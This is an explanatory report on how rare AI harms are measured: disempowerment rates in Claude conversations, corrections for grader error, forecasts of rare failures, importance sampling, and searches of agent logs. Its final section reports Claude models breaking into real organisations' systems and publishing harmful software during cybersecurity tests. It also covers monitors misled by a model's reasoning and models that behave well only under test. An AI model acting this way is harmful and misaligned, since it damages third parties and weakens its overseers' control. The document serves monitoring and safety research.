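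Clustering can hide rare events, because a single case of extreme misuse may fall below the minimum cluster size or be absorbed into a larger cluster with a bland title. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding such cases and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. But clustering can also reveal misuse that is not visible in a single conversation. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts turned out to be part of a spam operation. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

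Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with it. This gives outsiders a way to study real traffic without relying on public collections such as WildChat.

### What the researchers counted

*Who's in Charge?* defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values. A user who has Claude write a break-up message might agree with every word or regret it the next day. The researchers therefore measured three forms of disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

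| Form | What creates the potential | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports false or unfounded beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions to Claude | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

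They also graded four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

The sample held 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's consumer product between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious intent, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the seven scales. Finally, Clio clustered the flagged conversations only to describe what they had in common, so the minimum cluster size did not affect the rates.

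The researchers tested the screening on 5,000 other conversations by having Opus grade all of them. The screener had dropped about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. To test Opus, one person labelled 50 English conversations on the seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

The 96% offers only limited reassurance, because a grader that confuses moderate with severe is still within one level, and the study's main rates depend on telling the two apart. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

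The clusters exposed another kind of mistake. One scale was meant to detect users who treat Claude as their superior, but some of the flagged users had instead told Claude to call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among that scale's clustered conversations.

### How common the severe cases were

Opus rated 0.076% of the sample, or about one conversation in 1,300, as severe for reality distortion. Severe value judgment distortion and severe action distortion were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 daily cases of severe reality distortion.

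The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, versus about 5% in healthcare and in society and culture, and under 1% in software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they cannot be compared with the 0.076%.

Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations, which lowers Claude's overall rate. If coding conversations contributed no cases, a chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude and had the same other traffic but no coding would have a rate about 1.7 times as high. The figures therefore shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT, where programming is a much smaller part of use.

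In the clusters for reality distortion, Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and rarely invented falsehoods. In the severe clusters, it responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and the stories usually grew as the conversation went on.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users submit by clicking thumbs up or down for longer. The researchers used these submitted conversations to study change over a longer period. They graded 563,612 of them, about 43,000 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 plus a few thousand from November. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025.

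Rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The screener let through 21.6% of the rated conversations used to test it, nearly three times the 7.35% it let through in the random sample. Thumbs-up also rose from 76% of ratings to 84%, and software development's share of the rated conversations fell.

A change in who gives feedback could therefore produce the rise even if Claude became no more disempowering. Suppose users rate 600 coding conversations and 400 others in a month, and 20 of the others are disempowering, which is 2% of the total. If Claude gets better at coding and users rate only 300 coding conversations the next month, the same 20 disempowering conversations would be 2.9% of the 700 rated.

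Rates also rose within the subjects where disempowerment was most common, so a shift between subjects can't explain the whole increase. But the people who rate conversations can change within a subject too, for example if distressed users start giving more feedback about health conversations. Signs of vulnerability rose especially steeply, which fits either a change in who was rating or a greater willingness to confide in Claude. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the increase, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a more sudden jump. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic could avoid the problem of changing raters in future by grading a random sample of conversations every month and keeping the grades after it deletes the conversations.

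The rated conversations are better suited to showing what raters approve of. For each of the three forms of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall 79.8%, and this held across subjects. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to mark Claude down only for harm they recognise, as in the GPT-4o episode. Another possible explanation is that people who trust Claude more hand over more decisions and rate more generously. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

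Anthropic's training also uses preference models, which predict the better reply. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each 32 times, and picked the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so training with such a model would probably not remove the problem.

### What a single transcript leaves out

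The study graded each conversation separately, so someone who asks Claude every evening for a month whether to leave their partner might appear as thirty mild cases, even though the habit as a whole could amount to severe dependence. Transcripts also don't usually show what the user did next.

Opus looked for signs of actual disempowerment in the conversations and found that users had apparently adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of them, and had taken an action out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people never return to describe what happened or never realise that anything went wrong. But the figures are a lower bound only if there were few false alarms, and the researchers had checked the graders for actual disempowerment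 on just a handful of real examples.

Evidence of clinical harm has to come from other sources. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Because both studies began with people who were already unwell, they can show who is vulnerable and what chatbots say to them, but not what share of all users come to harm.

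The sample also excluded business traffic, so a coaching app that a company had built on Claude would be missing, even if its users relied on it for every decision. Anthropic (2026) separates out traffic from its programming interface in its June report on economic uses of Claude, so the company can analyse at least some business traffic.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain harm. A grader catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. It therefore reports a rate of 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and only 15% of its flags are correct.

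OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The false alarm rate has to be far below the rate of the harm for the raw count to be useful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. If the true rate of harm is also 0.1% and the grader catches 90% of real cases, the reported rate is about 90% too high.

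If both error rates are known, an analyst can recover the true rate. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The reported rate p is then

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, (0.59% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) gives the correct answer, 0.1%.

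However, the answer depends on the small difference between p and f. The table shows how the answer changes if the grader's figure is 0.59% and the analyst's figure for f is slightly wrong.

| False alarm rate used in the correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.40% | 0.21% |
| 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 0.55% | 0.04% |
| 0.60% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f doubles the estimate or makes it negative. An error in s matters much less. If the grader catches 80% of cases but the analyst assumes 90%, the estimate is off by only about an eighth.

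Measuring f precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. If people check 10,000 harmless conversations, the margin of error on f is about 0.14 points, which is larger than the rate being measured. Reducing it to 0.02 points would take nearly 500,000 conversations. Anyone who could label that many randomly chosen conversations would do better to count the real cases among them directly.

Checking the flags takes far less work. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 15% were flagged correctly, the rate of correctly flagged cases is 15% of 0.59%, or about 0.09%, with a margin of roughly a seventh either way. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives 0.1%. This method still requires an estimate of the catch rate, but the result no longer depends on f. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, handles the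 problem similarly by applying the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out. Of those reports, 78% were real cases.

Because of Clio's privacy design, nobody at Anthropic read the raw conversations in the random sample, so nobody could confirm the flags by hand. The researchers instead tested their graders on rated conversations, deliberately including many that an earlier grader had labeled severe. Error rates from that set may not apply to ordinary traffic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has the same problem with a grader that compares reviews of scientific papers, and describes the assumption that the grader's error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

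For severe reality distortion, the reported 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. The 95% margin for sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points, but this doesn't account for rating errors. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false flags, almost the whole total. The 50 hand-labelled conversations are too few to rule this out. Even if they contained no false alarms, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 6% or more.

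Without the screener, false alarms would be a bigger problem, since a 1% false alarm rate across the full sample would have produced about 15,000 false flags. The true rate could also be higher than reported. If there were no false alarms but the two models together caught fewer than 76% of severe cases, the true rate would be above one in 1,000. The evidence indicates that severe cases are uncommon, but 0.076% could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The researchers warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

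### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress and reports the figures in two units.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
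| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people, and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

The share of users is usually higher than the share of messages, because one message is enough to count a person who wrote about other things all week. For psychosis and mania, it is seven times higher. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% is 1.8 million messages, or about three for each of the 560,000 users. This estimate is rough because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%. The two figures for suicide can't be compared even roughly, because the user figure covers only explicit signs and the message figure includes implicit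 ones.

The similar figures of 0.07% for ChatGPT and 0.076% for Claude measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed possible symptoms in a given week, regardless of how well ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude appeared to support a serious false belief, whether or not the user was ill.

The sampling method can change the result, even within one company. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations at random and sometimes sampled replies at random, keeping the conversations they came from. Sampling replies favours long conversations, and many of the severe cases in Anthropic's study had fifty or more exchanges. If one conversation in 1,000 is affected and those conversations are ten times as long as the rest, about one reply in 100 comes from an affected conversation.

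The grader's error rates must also use the same unit as the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that handle transactions, measured the catch rate for patterns of failure but the reported rate for single turns, so it offers its corrected figures only as an illustration. False alarms add up across a user's messages. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user, someone who writes 20 messages in a week has a 0.02% chance of being counted by mistake. For someone who writes 200, the chance is 0.2%, which is higher than any of OpenAI's figures for users.

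OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but their agreement does not validate these estimates, because the reviewers judged the models' replies, not whether the users were ill. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers, and that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It does not give the error rates needed to correct the estimates.

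The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would stay near 0.07%, but if different people did each week and the user base stayed the same, it would be about 3.6%. Anthropic's study can't distinguish these cases for Claude either, because it did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

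OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. The figures could also change because people use ChatGPT more often over time, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports. Someone who writes more messages in a week has more chances to be flagged, so the share of users with signs of distress could rise even if the share of messages with such signs stayed the same.

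## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Anthropic could roughly estimate the rate of severe reality distortion because its grader flagged about 1,140 cases. A much rarer failure may not appear in a sample at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, since (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 is about 0.905. Over a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

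By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate in this example. To estimate the rate more closely without a far larger sample, an evaluator has to learn more from each conversation or choose conversations more likely to go wrong.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a bad reply to a given query its elicitation probability. A query that fails once in 1,000 attempts and one that fails once in a billion would both probably pass a single test, but their elicitation probabilities are very different. The method uses these probabilities to forecast the worst case among far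 more queries than the researchers test:

1. They draw test queries from the same source as the queries they expect after release, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share S of test queries that scored at least as high.
4. They fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
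5. They extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries they expect after release, and convert the score at that point back to a probability, Q(n).

Only one query in n should have an elicitation probability above Q(n), so Q(n) serves as a forecast for the worst of n queries. Rearranging the line gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. They base this choice on an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the assumption needs to be tested on data.

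Suppose that one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so −ln p falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the highest elicitation probability would be 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. The worst query among a million would then fail about once in 15 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

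The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top. If the one-in-1,000 value were one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

A developer may care more about whether any failure happens. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

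### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

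The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these errors would matter little in practice because the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

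In most of these tests, the "bad reply" was one fixed sentence per topic. Its probability takes little compute to calculate, but the measure leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

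They also looked for system prompts that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as those that favored seeking power or resisting shutdown. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, reports an average error of 0.05 for these forecasts and 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has yet made the model prefer the misaligned answer, and in those cases the forecasts had a smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

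Anthropic describes forecasting the risk from millions of queries after testing a few thousand. The experiments on the worst query stopped at 90,000 queries, because checking a forecast for millions would have cost too much. A large chatbot handles billions of messages, so a forecast for one would have to extrapolate several orders of magnitude beyond what the researchers checked.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

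The oversampling that Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures is a form of stratified sampling. An evaluator sorts conversations into groups, samples more heavily from the groups where failures seem likely, and then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its true share of traffic.

Suppose a cheap classifier marks 0.1% of conversations as dangerous-looking, and a new model fails in one of every 10,000 of these and nowhere else. The overall rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 dangerous-looking ones and probably no failures. If the evaluator replays 500,000 dangerous-looking and 500,000 ordinary conversations instead, about 50 failures turn up, and the estimate is

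0.001 × 50/500,000 + 0.999 × 0/500,000 = 0.0000001

That is the right answer, with a margin of error of about 28%, but the evaluator has to run the classifier on 500 million conversations to find enough that look dangerous.

Now suppose that ordinary conversations also fail once in 10 million, which doubles the true overall rate to two in 10 million. The sample has a 95% chance of containing none of these ordinary failures, in which case the estimate stays at one in 10 million, half the true rate. If the sample does contain an ordinary failure, that failure counts about 1,000 times as much as one in a dangerous-looking conversation, so the estimate jumps to 21 in 10 million, about ten times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but almost none of them are close to it.

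### Rare replies to a single request

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each case its own weight. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using models with only one to four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They knew from about four billion runs that the true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With about 65,000 runs, methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token, then gave those inputs less weight, did better than plain sampling.

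Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the request fixed and study the model's possible replies. They alter the model's internal activations to make it refuse less, sample k replies from this unsafe version, and compute

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the replies x

Here h(x) is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. A hundred such replies among 1,000 samples give an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000.

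The weights can become unstable here too. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so if the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the unsafe version does, the reply's weight is about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an unsafe version may fail often, but in different ways from the original. The estimate then misses the original's typical failures until one appears with a huge weight. Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by blending the unsafe version with the original and by letting the original finish replies that the unsafe version began.

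On five small open models, their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The paper lists some estimates as low as five in a trillion, which plain sampling could not check. Yang and colleagues checked estimates for events as rare as one in a billion, but used artificial events and two small models. For GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16.

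Repeated sampling also changes how safe a model looks. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama-3.1-8B. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of them, but at least one of 10,000 replies was harmful for 74%. Grader errors could greatly inflate the second figure. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to give at least one for 63% of requests. Importance sampling cannot reveal this error because it relies on the same grader.

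The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but blend it with the original in varying proportions and extrapolate the failure rate to the pure original. On one small model, this was more efficient than importance sampling at identifying the requests that would eventually get a harmful answer. Their approach relies on a straight-line trend that, as they acknowledge, may not hold elsewhere.

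### Whether future queries resemble the sample

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same generator, so they did not test what happens when usage changes. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may mostly reflect how harmful the prompts in the dataset are. If so, a different set of prompts could produce a different pattern.

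Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst query among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every query in the 70% was a rewording of one they had already tested. This made the task much easier than predicting what new users will ask.

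The forecasts also assume a smooth tail. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and extrapolating downwards. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which measurements above it would not predict. Similarly, one query in 100,000 might be in a language that the safety training barely covered, and the model might fail on such queries half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of these, and in that case its ten worst queries could not be used to predict these failures.

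Users also learn from one another. In the earlier example, the worst of a million queries fails 6.5% of the time, so one person who sends it once will probably get a harmless answer. If that person posts it on a forum and 10,000 people send it, the model will give about 650 harmful answers. This happens in practice, as with the jailbreak that WildChat users sent thousands of times. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adapt. They suggest updating the forecast with live traffic, which would help with gradual changes but could be too slow for a jailbreak that spreads within hours.

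### Failures that depend on an absent condition

A failure can be rare because ordinary queries produce it at random, once in a great many attempts, or because it depends on a rare condition. For example, a coding agent might behave perfectly until it finds a password to a company's servers, and then misuse the password every time. If no sampled conversation contains such a password, the agent's replies can all be safe no matter how many times the evaluator regenerates them. The elicitation probabilities would then not reflect the failure, so extrapolating from them could not predict it.

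Two models can have the same average failure rate but carry very different risks. Suppose one fails at random in one of every 10 million conversations, and the other fails whenever a particular condition arises, which happens in one of every 10 million. If a new feature makes the condition arise in 1% of conversations, the second model's failure rate rises 100,000-fold, while the first model's stays the same.

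Stratified sampling can help if some old conversations contain the condition that triggers the failure, but not if the condition arises only with the new model's abilities. Searching through artificial inputs works only if the search finds the trigger, and Wu and Hilton expect importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure as zero when it doesn't. They worry especially about a model that looks for signs that it is in real use and behaves well only in training. To detect such a model, they propose testing it on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. They also hope to estimate the probability of failure from a model's internal activations without finding a trigger, but this worked less well than importance sampling in their experiments.

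### What stress tests add

A stress test deliberately creates the dangerous condition. An evaluator can put a password in the agent's files, tell the agent that nobody is watching, or have experts try to break its safeguards. A failure shows that the model can behave this way and gives developers a problem to fix, even if no user has ever triggered the behaviour.

The failure rate in such a test is not a frequency in use, which also depends on how often the condition arises:

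failures in use from this condition = share of use with the condition × failure rate under the condition

If an agent misuses a password in 20% of tests that include one, and one real task in a million includes one, misuse would occur in one of every 5 million real tasks. The tests estimate only the 20%, and that estimate is good only if the tests resemble the real situation and the agent does not behave differently because it recognises them as tests.

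Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts show how far apart the two rates can be.

| Failure | Hard prompts failed | Real failures per 100,000 replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 failed the violence prompts 2.5 times as often as the sexual content prompts, but in real use sexual content failures were eight times as common as violence failures. Multiplying both test scores by the same factor therefore wouldn't give the real failure rates.

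Automated searches for failures have the same limitation. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by trying the wrong kind of attack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, track probabilities during the search, using prompts that software generates from random numbers. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

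Once a stress test has shown that a condition is dangerous, an evaluator can search deployment logs to estimate how often the condition arises in real use, which the test does not measure. The condition arises at least as often as the failures it causes and may be easier to recognise.

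## Agent incidents that earlier searches of the records missed

Searching logs for dangerous conditions works only if the search covers the right logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Although these records came from tests, the models were acting as agents on real systems, so the records are hard to search for many of the same reasons as those of agents in ordinary use.

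### What happened

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

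Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

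The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

### Three searches

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

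| Search | Transcripts | How Anthropic chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | Came to light while staff gathered transcripts for an outside review | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Reported in September | About 481 million | A wide net that included tests, training and sub-agents' logs | The same four, and nothing else as severe |

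The July search found relevant transcripts because it was targeted. If 4 of the 481 million transcripts matter, a random sample of 141,000 would contain about 0.001 of them on average (4 × 141,000 ÷ 481,000,000), so the chance of including even one would be roughly one in 850. Counting all seven runs raises the expected number only to about 0.002. A random sample would need about 167 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven.

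Anthropic picked the tests where it thought Claude could break into real systems, so six runs in 141,006 is not the rate at which Claude does this across all tests, or in general. The rule of three does not apply either, because it assumes a random sample.

A targeted search can miss whatever its criterion leaves out, however many transcripts it covers. To apply the July criterion, Anthropic had to know which tests had internet access, but the incidents had happened because it was wrong about that. Anthropic says it used an "agentic search", done by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. This suggests that the missed transcripts were never among the 141,006, in which case reading those more carefully would not have helped.

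The September search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed these. The result is much stronger evidence than July's, but it depends heavily on the first stage. Claude did not review the other roughly 472 million transcripts, so the search would have missed an agent that broke into a real system if its transcript contained none of the signs.

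The search found all four known incidents again, which is a modest test of the method. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in 20. The search's designers also knew about these four beforehand, so it may work less well on incidents unlike them.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own records had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations (METR, 2026). It promised a more detailed update, and Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for that update before relying on the first result.

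Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data, among other things. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House on these and notified each agency. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, so they do not contradict the September result of "nothing else as severe".

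### Why agents are harder to check than chatbots

A grader can often judge a chatbot's reply from the conversation alone, but an agent's transcript may not contain the fact that makes an action harmful. An attack on a real company can look the same in a transcript as an attack on a convincing copy, and in these tests the instructions said that everything was a copy. The software that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and when outside systems began to install it, the model took them for part of the exercise. Investigators need network logs or information from the affected organisations to find out what really happened. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

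The length of the runs also makes these incidents hard to detect. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and never revised that conclusion. A monitor that read only the later part of the transcript would see what looked like a model working through an exercise.

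A monitor that reads everything can be misled by the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents in the test, but Anthropic considers this one the most worrying. In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw single results from the run without what came before. They were much more likely than the model had been during the run to take those results as evidence of a real system. It may therefore be best to use several monitors that see different parts of the record, including one that sees the actions and their results without the model's explanations.

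An agent can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which keep their own logs. One sub-agent might collect account details and another use them, and each log could look harmless. Anthropic included sub-agents' logs in its wide search, but a reviewer who reads each log separately can still miss harm spread across several. All four known incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, so finding them again does not show how well the search detects harm of this kind.

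Separate logs also make incident rates harder to interpret. If an agent divides every task among nine sub-agents, each task produces ten transcripts, so 481 million transcripts cover only about 48 million tasks. The incident rate per transcript would then be a tenth of the rate per task.

AI developers see the least when other companies build agents on their models. The customer's software sends requests to Claude through the API and carries out the actions Claude chooses. Anthropic receives those requests but may not know whether a person approved an action, what the action did, or which requests belonged to the same job.

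Studies based on such records tend to leave these customers out. Anthropic excluded API, Team and Enterprise customers from the pilot that let outside institutions study Claude's traffic. METR used the pilot to compare use of the coding agent Claude Code before and after a model release in spring 2026, but the sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. An agent with access to a bank's or hospital's systems would probably run under one of the excluded plans.

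### How much activity anyone monitors

Anthropic had better access to its own tests than to its customers' agents, but it did not check all of those tests. It had built monitoring for its employees' coding agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this work missed evaluations, especially those in environments run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

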